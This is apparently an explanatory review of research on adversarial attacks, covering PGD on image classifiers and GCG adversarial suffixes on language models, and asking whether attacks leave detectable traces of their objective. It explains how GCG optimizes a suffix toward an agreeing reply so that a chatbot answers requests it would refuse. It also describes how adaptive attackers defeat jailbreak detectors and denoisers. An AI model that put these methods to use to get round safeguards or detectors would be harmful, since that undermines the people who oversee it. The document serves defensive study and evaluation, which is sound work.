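# Do optimization-based attacks on AI models necessarily leave traces of their objective?

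## How optimized attacks work, and three things a trace could reveal

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make an AI model give the output they want. It might be a photograph that looks unchanged to people but that an image classifier now labels "ostrich", or a request that a chatbot would normally refuse, followed by a string of odd characters that gets the chatbot to answer. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation.

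Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for inputs they found by optimization. For each image, they chose a label and searched for the smallest change that would make a neural network assign that label. They succeeded on every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

Most attacks since then have worked the same way. The attacker chooses an objective for the search to optimize, such as a target class for an image or a target opening for a chatbot's reply. An algorithm then adjusts the input, pixel by pixel or token by token, until a particular model's output fits the objective. It is reasonable to suspect that so much tuning leaves traces, but harder to say whether it must leave them and whether they would show what the attacker wanted. The answers depend largely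 on what counts as a trace.

### Images: projected gradient descent

The standard attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a single update that the attacker repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

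Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is its correct label, $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The loss $L$ grows as the model becomes less confident in the correct label. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss would rise if each pixel's value increased. The function $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the direction, up or down, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

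The remaining symbols define and enforce the size limit. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, usually those that change no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has passed this limit back to it. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a pixel on the usual scale of 0 to 255 can change by at most 8 levels. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

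As written, the update only pushes the model away from the correct label, so any wrong answer counts as success. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) calls this an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class in advance and lowers the loss for that class instead. An untargeted attack has no chosen class, so inspecting the perturbation cannot recover one.

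One experiment by Mądry and colleagues also limits what a trace could look like. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final loss was nearly the same every time. But the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and nearly at right angles to one another. The same image, objective and algorithm can therefore yield a very large number of different perturbations. Any trace they share would have to be a common property rather than a fixed pattern.

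Attackers do not always need access to the model they want to fool, because an adversarial example optimized on one model often works on another. Researchers call this transfer. Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer in their first experiments on handwritten digits. Examples built to fool one network raised the error rate of a second, smaller network to 20.3%, while random noise of greater average size caused it no errors.

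### Text: greedy coordinate gradient

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can't adjust a token slightly, as they could a pixel's brightness, and for years this made automated attacks on text unreliable. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) overcame this problem with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which swaps tokens, guided by gradients, to make a chosen reply more likely. The attacker leaves the request unchanged and optimizes only an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens added to the end.

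The objective is the opening of the model's reply. In the notation of Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p_\theta\left(y^\star \mid q \oplus s\right)$$

where $q$ is the request, $s$ is the suffix, $\oplus$ joins the two, and $y^\star$ is the opening the attacker has chosen. In words, it is the negative log-probability that the model begins its reply with that opening, given the request plus the suffix. If the model gives the opening a probability of one in a million, the loss is about 13.8. At one in two it is about 0.7, and at certainty it is zero.

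Zou and colleagues give two reasons for targeting only the opening of the model's response, even though the attacker wants the rest. A harmful request has many acceptable answers, so demanding one exact answer would make the search needlessly hard. It would also tie the suffix to a single request, and they wanted a suffix that works for many. They therefore chose a phrase of agreement that restates the request, expecting that a model that begins by agreeing will carry on. Restating the request is important because, if the target were only a word like "sure", the search could find a suffix that merely changes the subject to something harmless.

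The search therefore optimizes for an opening phrase, while the attacker wants the content that follows it. The subject of that content comes from the request, which is written in plain words in the prompt and which the search never changes.

A low loss also doesn't guarantee success. Attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted, varies widely between models. Zou and colleagues elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an open model. Najmuldeen and Mousavi, who ran the search for only 150 steps, reached 28% on a Llama 3 model and 44% to 54% on a Llama 2 model.

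Transfer is less settled for text than for images. The original GCG work reported that suffixes optimized on open models had success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found rates of 0% to 12% for GCG suffixes across four closed models. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues tested some newer models and reviewed apparent successes by hand, but the gap is large.

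GCG is also only one kind of search. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider gradient methods still unreliable against language models and recommend reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers instead. In the automated methods, a language model proposes whole prompts and the search keeps those that score well. These optimized prompts can read as ordinary prose rather than gibberish.

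### Tampering, method and objective

People who say that an attack "leaves a trace" may mean any of three things:

- A trace of tampering is evidence that someone optimized the input at all.
- A trace of method is evidence of which attack algorithm, or which source model, produced it.
- A trace of objective is evidence of what the attacker wanted the model to do.

Evidence of tampering doesn't necessarily reveal the attack's objective, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a defender finds a universal GCG suffix in a log, cut off from the request it came with. Nobody types twenty such tokens by accident, so the suffix is strong evidence of tampering. But the attacker optimized that one string to work with many requests on different subjects, so the defender can't recover the request from it. Someone who recognizes GCG output will guess that the aim was to get past a refusal, and will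 probably be right, but that guess relies on knowing what people use GCG for.

An input's adversarial form can trigger a detector even when its purpose is harmless. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) put harmless requests in the wrappers that jailbreaks use, such as role-play scenarios and encodings. Specialized jailbreak detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of these inputs, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. The researchers attribute the difference to the specialized detectors responding to adversarial form rather than harmful intent. They did not run optimization attacks, so this is a parallel and not a direct measurement for suffixes.

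The independence runs the other way as well. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions makes its purpose perfectly clear, and no one optimized anything.

### "Usually" and "must"

To test whether attacks usually leave traces, one can collect a few thousand that people have run and count how many a detector catches. The claim that attacks must leave traces covers every input that would achieve the objective within the attacker's limits, including those nobody has found yet, so no number of detected attacks can establish it, whereas a single undetected one refutes it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about defences generally, calling robustness "a negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack gets through.

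(In one trivial sense attacks do always leave a trace. The perturbation is a difference from the original input, and anyone holding both versions could subtract one from the other. Defenders rarely have the original, so the interesting question is what shows in the altered input alone.)

The choice of attacker determines which of the two claims a test addresses. A non-adaptive attacker takes no account of the detector. The search optimizes the model's output without controlling the input's other properties, any of which might give the attack away. An attacker with a reason to control those properties might be able to. An adaptive attacker knows of the detector and also optimizes to avoid it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that an attack is adaptive only if the attacker builds it after the defenders have fixed every detail of the defence. Such an attack directly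 searches for a counterexample to the claim that attacks must leave traces.

The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same detector. Carlini and Wagner retested a 2017 scheme that trains an image classifier with an extra output class for adversarial inputs. On handwritten digits, the scheme caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, using perturbations that were about 10% larger on average. After testing ten detectors, they concluded that there were "no known intrinsic properties" separating adversarial images from regular ones. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 language model defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

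An adaptive attack that fails is much weaker evidence than one that succeeds. It may fail because of a fixable mistake, or because the defence scrambles the gradients that the search follows without removing the adversarial inputs. So adaptive testing can refute the claim that attacks must leave traces of their objective, but can only lend it some support. Establishing the claim takes a proof, and Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs in this area generally cover a specific set of examples and perturbations up to a specific size, and guarantee nothing about any other input.

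Proofs can also show how strong a detection claim is. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) shows how to turn a detector that holds up against every perturbation up to size $\varepsilon$ into an impractically slow classifier that labels images correctly under every perturbation up to $\varepsilon/2$. He applied this result to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. It is more likely that those detectors were weaker than their tests suggested.

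All of this also applies to traces of method and objective. A claim that attacks must reveal their objective should be tested against attackers who are trying to hide it. Detecting that an input was tampered with wouldn't show whether the claim is true.

### How detectors are scored

A detector usually gives each input a score and flags everything above a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender runs the detector on harmless inputs and decides what share of them it may wrongly flag, which is the false positive rate. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the harmless scores. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacks that score above the threshold.

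A detector's detection rate and false positive rate mean little separately, and you can't tell either one from accuracy alone. Carlini and Wagner note that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags a harmless input, or worthless if it catches attacks by flagging many harmless images too. They ask researchers to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

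The limit on false positives is strict because harmless inputs usually far outnumber attacks. If a service receives a million harmless prompts and 100 attacks, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would raise 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. For the same reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which tests detectors that screen everything an AI agent reads from its tools, reports detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

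The other common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) explains that it equals the probability that a random positive example (here an attack) scores higher than a random negative one (here a harmless input). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it averages over all thresholds, including those that would flag half of all harmless inputs.

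That averaging can hide poor detection at low false positive rates. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that reads a language model's internal activations. On one family of suffix attacks against Llama 3, the detector had an AUROC of 0.918, but at a threshold set for 5% false positives it caught only one attack in 500. Both figures can be true because if every attack scored above 92% of harmless prompts and below the other 8%, AUROC would be 0.92 and detection at 5% false positives would be zero. Small changes in the threshold can also matter a lot. For the same attacks on Llama 2, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

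The detector's false-positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs are used to set its threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of a tidy collection of written instructions, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. They tested only published attacks, none of which took the detector into account. An adaptive attacker could always use those same attacks, so the reported detection rates are at best an upper limit on the rate against such an attacker.

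## Whether a perturbation carries features of its target class

An attacker can't leave out the part of a perturbation that changes the model's answer, so that part is a natural place to look for a trace of the objective. If an attack gets a classifier to label a bird "cat", it may do so by adding something cat-like to the picture. A classifier small enough to solve by hand shows how much of this is necessary.

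### A classifier with 100 pixels

Take a classifier that multiplies each of an image's 100 pixels by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the image counts as the target class if the total, its score, is high enough. Suppose an image falls short by 0.5. Writing $w$ for the list of weights and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the attacker needs

$$w \cdot \delta = 0.5$$

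The smallest solution raises each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.05 and lowers each of the others by 0.05. Each pixel then contributes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and 100 of them contribute 0.5. No other solution has a smaller maximum change per pixel or a smaller overall length (the square root of the summed squares, here 0.5). This perturbation is a scaled copy of the weights, so anyone who could subtract the original image would see exactly what the classifier responds to.

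If the attacker's size limit is 0.05 per pixel, that is the only perturbation that works. With a looser limit there are many more, all of the form

$$\delta = 0.5\,w + v, \qquad w \cdot v = 0$$

The attack requires only the first term. The second, $v$, has no effect on the score, so it can point anywhere in the remaining 99 dimensions and can be much larger than the first.

The forced part isn't suspicious in itself, because real members of the target class also score high along $w$, which is how the classifier recognizes them. A defender who has only the altered image can compute $w \cdot x$ and find that it's high, but this only reproduces the classifier's output. The attack must leave a trace of its objective here, but only in a sense too weak to be useful.

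A second classifier makes the trace more useful. Suppose someone independently trains one for the same task, and its weights have the same size as the first classifier's and agree with them in sign on 80 of the 100 pixels. The smallest perturbation that raises the first classifier's score by 0.5 then raises the second's by 0.3, which also moves it toward the attacker's target. Other perturbations raise the first score by 0.5 and leave the second unchanged, but the smallest of these has length 0.625, 25% longer than the first perturbation. The required length increases as the two classifiers agree on more pixels, and if they agreed on all of them, no such perturbation would exist.

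If a real network responds to certain directions because they are patterns in the data, a perturbation along them carries some features of the target class, and other networks will probably have learned the same patterns. If the network responds to them only because of accidents in its own training, the perturbation may carry none of those features.

### Patterns that predict the class but break easily

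Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these directions are patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

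It is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. Suppose the 100-pixel score averages +0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.05 can shift the score by 0.5, which lowers the first average to −0.2, on the wrong side of zero. A feature with the same averages that depends on a single pixel with a weight of 1 would shift by only 0.05. Features that add up weak evidence from many pixels are therefore easy to flip, even though they may predict the class very well. Ordinary training doesn't discourage a network from using them, because it reinforces whatever lowers the loss.

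Such features aren't peculiar to everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical images as well.

### The relabelling experiment

To test whether perturbations contain these features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they chose a target class and used PGD to perturb the image slightly toward it. They then relabelled the image as the target class, so a bird perturbed toward "cat" was labelled "cat". To a person, the whole collection looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on it from scratch and tested it on clean photographs with their true labels.

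In the random-label version, they drew each target class at random. In the shifted-label version, they moved every class one place along the list, so all the birds became "cats" and all the cats became "deer". The shifted-label version is the harder test because a network that learned from the visible content of those images would learn to call birds "cats" and would get almost every clean photograph wrong.

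The new network labelled 43.7% of clean photographs correctly in the shifted-label version and 63.3% in the random-label version. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the ordinary data gave 95.3%. On a nine-class selection from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the figures were 64.4% and 87.9%.

This is good evidence that perturbations carry a trace of their objective. In the shifted-label version, every training image labeled "cat" was a bird plus a perturbation aimed at "cat". If the new network can still recognize real cats, those perturbations must have something in common with real cats. Five other architectures could also learn from the same images, so what the perturbations carry is not specific to the attacked network. The original attacks transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from these images, which fits the idea that attacks transfer when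 two networks rely on the same features.

Two comparisons make the result more convincing. Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often the shifted-label network gave clean images their shifted labels, such as calling a bird a "cat". It did so only 16.2% of the time, so the perturbations had outweighed the visible content. They then rebuilt the shifted-label collection using a network trained to resist perturbations. PGD had little effect on this network, so a new network trained on the resulting images had no effective perturbation to learn from and learned the visible content instead. It scored 5.8% on true labels and 65.5% on shifted ones.

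These features may not all be *non-robust*. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) points out that a perturbation also shifts robust features slightly toward the target. With random labels, the robust content of the original images averages out, so a classifier can learn from even a slight shift. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. In the random-label version, it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean photographs, which is a lower bound on how much robust features contribute. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.) In the shifted-label version, it reached 6.81%, worse than guessing, so Goh found no leak there and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%.

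Goh's result qualifies the theory of Ilyas and colleagues more than it qualifies the claim that a perturbation carries a trace of its target class, because even a faint robust cue for "cat" is a feature of that class.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) offer a rival explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. Natural images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. They argue that training pulls the boundary between two classes, cats and guacamole in their example, very close to this surface. Training then dents the boundary slightly so that it passes just below the cat images and just above the guacamole images. In their account, an attack pushes a cat image straight off the surface and through the boundary. Real images don't differ from one another in that direction, which would explain why the perturbation looks like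 noise and not like guacamole.

The same picture explains the relabelling result. The attack moves each cat image down through the boundary and each guacamole image up through it. A new network trained on the displaced images with swapped labels has to place its boundary between their old and new positions. This is roughly where the first network's boundary was, so the new network classifies clean images correctly.

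Shamir and colleagues say their account doesn't necessarily contradict the feature-based one. In both accounts, the perturbation depends systematically on the target, and a second network can learn that dependence. The accounts differ on whether the perturbation contains any features that the target class has in real images. The relabelling experiment alone can't settle this, because both accounts predict its result.

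The experiment also falls well short of providing a way to detect attacks. The new network trained on a whole set of perturbed images, each labeled with its target class. A network that trains on thousands of images can learn from a correlation far too weak to see in any one of them. Cat features in an image are also no evidence of tampering, since ordinary photos of cats contain them too.

A mismatch might be a picture with the visible shapes of a bird but fine patterns typical of a cat. Unaltered photographs can also have such mismatches. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of ordinary test images on which standard networks do worse than robust ones, and attributes the errors to non-robust features. A detector that looked for mismatches would probably flag some of these images.

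### What people can see in a perturbation

A typical perturbation looks like static when magnified. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that this noise hid recognizable shapes. For each of 200 images, they ran the attack ten times on each of 270 networks, adding a little random noise to the image each time, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations.

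For untargeted attacks, the averaged perturbations showed shapes from the original class. The one for a picture of a shark was a sort of negative of the shark, which lowers the contrast of the parts that identify it. People who saw only the averaged perturbations picked the original class out of 20 options 80.7% of the time. A network not used to make them was right 56.0% of the time, compared with 5.5%, about the same as guessing, on perturbations made with a single network.

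Target-class features appeared only when the two classes were similar. Averaged perturbations from "hen" to "cock" enlarged and reddened the crest, and those from "Siamese cat" to "tiger" added stripes and orange fur. Between distant classes, such as a car and a snake, the perturbations differed from network to network and tended to cancel out when averaged. This suggests that attacks often don't have to add one particular set of target features. An attacker also normally sends only one perturbation from one network, so the defender has no others to average it with.

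In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that the static might contain such shapes because many non-robust features respond to small pieces of visible ones, such as a cat's whiskers. To check, they took networks trained on relabelled images, as in the shifted-label version above, and tested them on images rebuilt to keep only robust features. The networks scored between 21.8% and 25.4%. If non-robust features were statistical quirks unrelated to the robust ones, the networks should have done no better than guessing, which is 11% for nine classes.

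Some perturbations look like their target class. A universal perturbation is a single pattern an attacker can add to many different images. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) made them for ten ImageNet classes and found patterns resembling dog and cat heads, birds, mushrooms and the outlines of cars. When they cut the perturbations into patches, the patches that fooled the network most often were the most recognizable. The universal perturbations still had some effect when shifted across the image, whereas ordinary perturbations did no better than chance when shifted more than eight pixels.

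Universal perturbations did much worse than ordinary ones in the relabelling experiment, despite their recognizable shapes. In the random-label version, a network trained on ordinary perturbations reached 74.5% on clean images, and one trained on universal perturbations reached 23.2%. Universal perturbations also transferred less. Optimizing one perturbation for 16 images at once was enough to cut accuracy to 34.3%, although the shapes only became obvious at around 64 images. An attack can therefore leave a trace that people recognize easily but a network learns little from, or the reverse.

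### Perturbations without target features

Attacks usually add features of the target class, but Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that they don't have to. He looked for perturbations that would fool one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting points, still classified the image correctly. He then measured how often the perturbations also fooled another network outside the ten, and repeated the shifted-label experiment. In the results below, no pixel changes by more than 8/255.

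| | PGD | Nakkiran's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Transfer to a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Retrained network, accuracy on true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Retrained network, accuracy on shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The attack works almost as well as PGD, but the trace measured by the relabelling experiment almost disappears. The retrained network learned to call birds "cats" because the perturbations contained nothing that would train it to do otherwise. Nakkiran found the same pattern when he limited the perturbation's overall length instead. The attack succeeded 99.3% of the time, but its transfer rate was 1.7%, compared with 82.5% for PGD. The retrained network's accuracy on true labels was 2.8%, compared with 33.2% for PGD.

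Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns to exploit. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a network trained until it had fitted the wrong labels too was vulnerable to changes of 0.01 on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had fitted those labels. The weakness came from bending the decision boundary around mislabelled examples, so an attack on it has no non-robust features of black or white to use.

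Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features. Removing bugs from models therefore won't eliminate adversarial examples, they argued. They welcomed Nakkiran's perturbations as further evidence that transfer and features go together, since preventing one had also prevented the other. His collection also falls on the trend line they had drawn between how well attacks transfer to an architecture and how much that architecture learns from them.

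They also argued that PGD does more than leak a few features of the target class by accident. If the leak were small, they wrote, the retrained network would mostly learn the visible content, but theirs learned more from the target-class features (43.7% against 16.2%). This result seems to depend on the attack's settings, because in Nakkiran's own PGD run with the 8/255 limit, the network learned more from the visible content (40.4% against 23.7%).

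The two sides hardly disagree about the facts. Nakkiran showed that a targeted attack on an image classifier can succeed nearly every time without carrying target-class features that another network can learn, so attacks don't have to leave such features behind.

Removing the trace this way lowers the success rate by one percentage point and has two other drawbacks. Nakkiran had to train ten extra networks for the same task. More importantly, his perturbations don't transfer, and an attacker without access to the model's gradients may have to rely on transfer. Such an attacker can't use this method, because if a targeted attack transfers, other networks will by definition tend to output the target, and a defender who runs one of them can identify the target from its output.

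### How the mix changes with size

Given that both kinds of perturbation exist, how common is each? Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured this with an ensemble. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting point, and averaged the four networks' outputs into one set of class probabilities $\tilde f$. They then compared those probabilities before and after the attack:

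$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}}) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\right)}{\rho}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between clean images of the two classes involved. A value of 1 therefore means the perturbation changed the ensemble's output as much as replacing a clean image of a bird with one of a cat would. A value near 0 means the perturbation fooled the attacked network but barely changed the outputs of the others. Crawford and colleagues call perturbations with values near 0 "adversarial bugs".

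With targeted PGD on CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10 fell from 64.3% at a size limit of 1/255 to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So most of the successful attacks at 1/255 were bugs, although the network still classified two thirds of the images correctly at that limit. At 8/255, nearly every successful perturbation used features that the other networks shared.

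This is consistent with the 100-pixel example, in which the smallest perturbation reveals the most, because that perturbation reveals the weights of the network under attack. Those weights can include accidents of training as well as patterns from the data, and in these networks a perturbation that used the accidents could apparently often cross the boundary in a shorter distance.

The figure for 8/255 does not hold for every attack, either. Nakkiran worked at the same limit, and almost none of his perturbations transferred. Crawford and colleagues also made non-transferring perturbations at 16/255 that hit their target 98.1% of the time. Large perturbations usually carry target features because PGD tends to find those first, but an attacker who searches for perturbations without them can still succeed. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive features do most to shape the loss during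 training, so gradients lead toward them.

Training a network on adversarial examples can also increase the proportion of successful attacks that carry no features of the target class. Far fewer attacks succeeded against such a network at 8/255, but 36.6% of those that did were bugs by the same measure, compared with 0.2% for the standard network.

The measure assumes that networks trained from different starting points learn the same features. If one network learned a real pattern that the other four missed, an attack that used that pattern would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues checked the assumption by repeating the relabelling experiment with non-transferring perturbations. The new networks scored 7.8% and 11.3% on clean images, compared with 33.4% and 62.0% for PGD perturbations. Crawford and colleagues add that the two kinds of perturbation probably lie on a continuum. Because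 the measure needs the original image, it can be used to study attacks but not to detect them.

### Whether removing one trace creates another

Crawford and colleagues also tested whether each kind of perturbation still worked after slight changes to the image. They applied the same random alterations they had used to train the networks: mirror flips, crops, rotations of up to two degrees and small shifts in colour. After these alterations, 95.1% of the images with PGD perturbations still got the target label and 4.5% went back to the label of the original image. With the non-transferring perturbations, 3.9% kept the target label and 85.7% went back to the original one.

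In this experiment, removing one trace created another. Without features of the target class, the perturbation does not move a second network's prediction toward that class, but it stops working on the first network when the image is cropped. A defender could classify each image along with a few altered copies and flag it if the labels disagree. If the copies return to the original label, the image as received would have the attacker's target label and the copies would have the correct one, which is a clearer trace of the objective than the one the attacker removed.

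However, this effect has not been tested as a detector. Nobody set a threshold or measured how often clean images change their label under the same alterations, which would determine the false positive rate. Crawford and colleagues note that the effect depends on how strong the alterations were in training. They also adapted their attacks to the ensemble but not to the alterations, including cropping.

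In the 100-pixel example, an attacker could in general adapt to both. Keeping a second classifier's output unchanged adds one equation that the perturbation must satisfy, and keeping the effect under a given crop or flip adds another. The 99 free directions leave room for many such conditions, though each makes the perturbation somewhat larger. Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attacks on detectors also suggest that attackers can adapt.

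Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss of deep networks around individual images and found that bugs sit in narrow dips, while perturbations that use shared features sit in broad ones, much as natural images do. A narrow dip would explain why small alterations undo a bug and why other networks don't share it. If so, an attacker who needs a stable perturbation may have to find one in a broad dip, which would carry features of the target class.

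A defender-side experiment by Crawford and colleagues gives this some support. They trained networks with sharpness-aware minimization, which favours solutions where the loss stays low under small changes to the network's weights. The share of bugs at a perturbation size of 1/255 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the size needed to introduce target features stayed at about 3/255. The method apparently removed many of the narrow dips without affecting the features.

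Universal perturbations are a partial counterexample, because they can be stable without carrying a strong learnable trace. They survive being moved around the image better than ordinary perturbations do, but they transfer less and a new network learns less from them. They may still reveal the target to a person who magnifies the pattern and sees, for example, a bird. Park and colleagues weren't trying to remove any trace, so their results don't show how much of it an attacker could remove.

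It seems more likely than not that an attacker with full access to the network could weaken both traces at once by using a larger perturbation. But none of these experiments tried it, and the perturbation might have to be much larger, particularly against a network that its owner had trained to have few narrow dips.

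## Recovering the method and the objective from an attacked input

Many of the measurements so far compared an attacked image with its clean original, which a defender rarely has. A defender with only the attacked image and the model can see which label the model outputs, but doesn't know whether that label is wrong, what the right one would be, or how the attacker changed the image. Most attempts to find out start by estimating the perturbation.

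### Estimating the perturbation

*Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Gong, Yao et al., 2022) defines the problem as estimating the perturbation $\delta$ from an attacked image $x' = x + \delta$, given either the attacked model or a substitute for it, and then inferring the image's true class and the region the attack exploited.

Their tool is a denoiser $D$, a neural network that takes an attacked image and outputs a guess at the clean one. Subtracting the guess gives an estimate of the perturbation:

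$$\hat\delta = x' - D(x')$$

Training $D$ to minimize pixel errors on pairs of attacked and clean images worked badly. After denoising, the attacked models gave the original label to only 42.8% of test images. Perturbations are so small that a denoiser can get every pixel nearly right without removing whatever changes the label.

Gong and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on a classifier's output. The penalty is lower when the denoised image gets the same label as the clean image, and when the clean image plus $\hat\delta$ gets the same wrong label as the attacked image. They trained this denoiser on 37,500 images made by running three attacks on five ImageNet classifiers. It restored the original label for 85.7% of test images, and the estimated perturbation reproduced the wrong label for 80.4%. A defender couldn't check an estimate this way, because computing the second figure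 requires the clean originals.

The second figure is still the better test of whether the estimate is right, because a method can restore the label without recovering the perturbation. Gong and colleagues showed this by giving PGD the true class of each attacked image and using it to push the image back toward that class. This restored the right label up to 99.8% of the time, but the resulting estimates of the perturbation reproduced the wrong label at most 7.2% of the time. PGD had added a second perturbation to the first, leaving the images further from the originals than before.

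Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most support a given class, was used to find the region an attack exploited. For a ptarmigan (a bird) that an attack had caused the model to classify as a "shower curtain", the map shows which parts of the image most supported that label. Maps based on the new denoiser's estimates matched the true maps more closely than those from two simpler denoisers.

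They also tested the denoiser on attacks that were not in its training data:

| Attack | Original label restored | Wrong label reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Same three attacks as in training | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks | 94.6% | 88.4% |
| Feature attack, known for evading detectors | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| Wasserstein attack, which uses a different size limit | 97.5% | 37.5% |
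| Adaptive PGD | 36.3% | 57.1% |

The Wasserstein attack limits how far brightness moves across the image instead of how much each pixel changes. The denoiser almost always undid the attack but usually failed to capture what it had removed.

The adaptive attacker had a copy of the denoiser and optimized perturbations to survive denoising. The denoised images were about as close to the originals, pixel for pixel, as in the ordinary test, but nearly two thirds of them did not regain their original label. This attacker was only trying to keep the label wrong. Nobody tried to make the estimated perturbation point to a false target, which would test more directly whether an attacker can hide the objective.

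### Identifying the attack algorithm

An estimated perturbation may also reveal which algorithm produced it. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, 2021) identified attacks and some of their settings from pixel statistics. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) found that algorithms differ in which parts of the image and network they affect.

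Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, measured how much identifying an attack depends on having the clean original. They trained a network to distinguish 17 classes, made up of four attacks at four strengths each and a fifth attack at one strength. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

Given the true perturbation, the network identified the attack 99.4% of the time. Given the attacked image, it averaged 54.8%, with large differences between training runs. The most practical version estimated the perturbation using JPEG compression, which discards fine detail that people barely notice, including much of a typical perturbation. Given the difference between each attacked image and its compressed copy, the network identified 85.05% of attacks.

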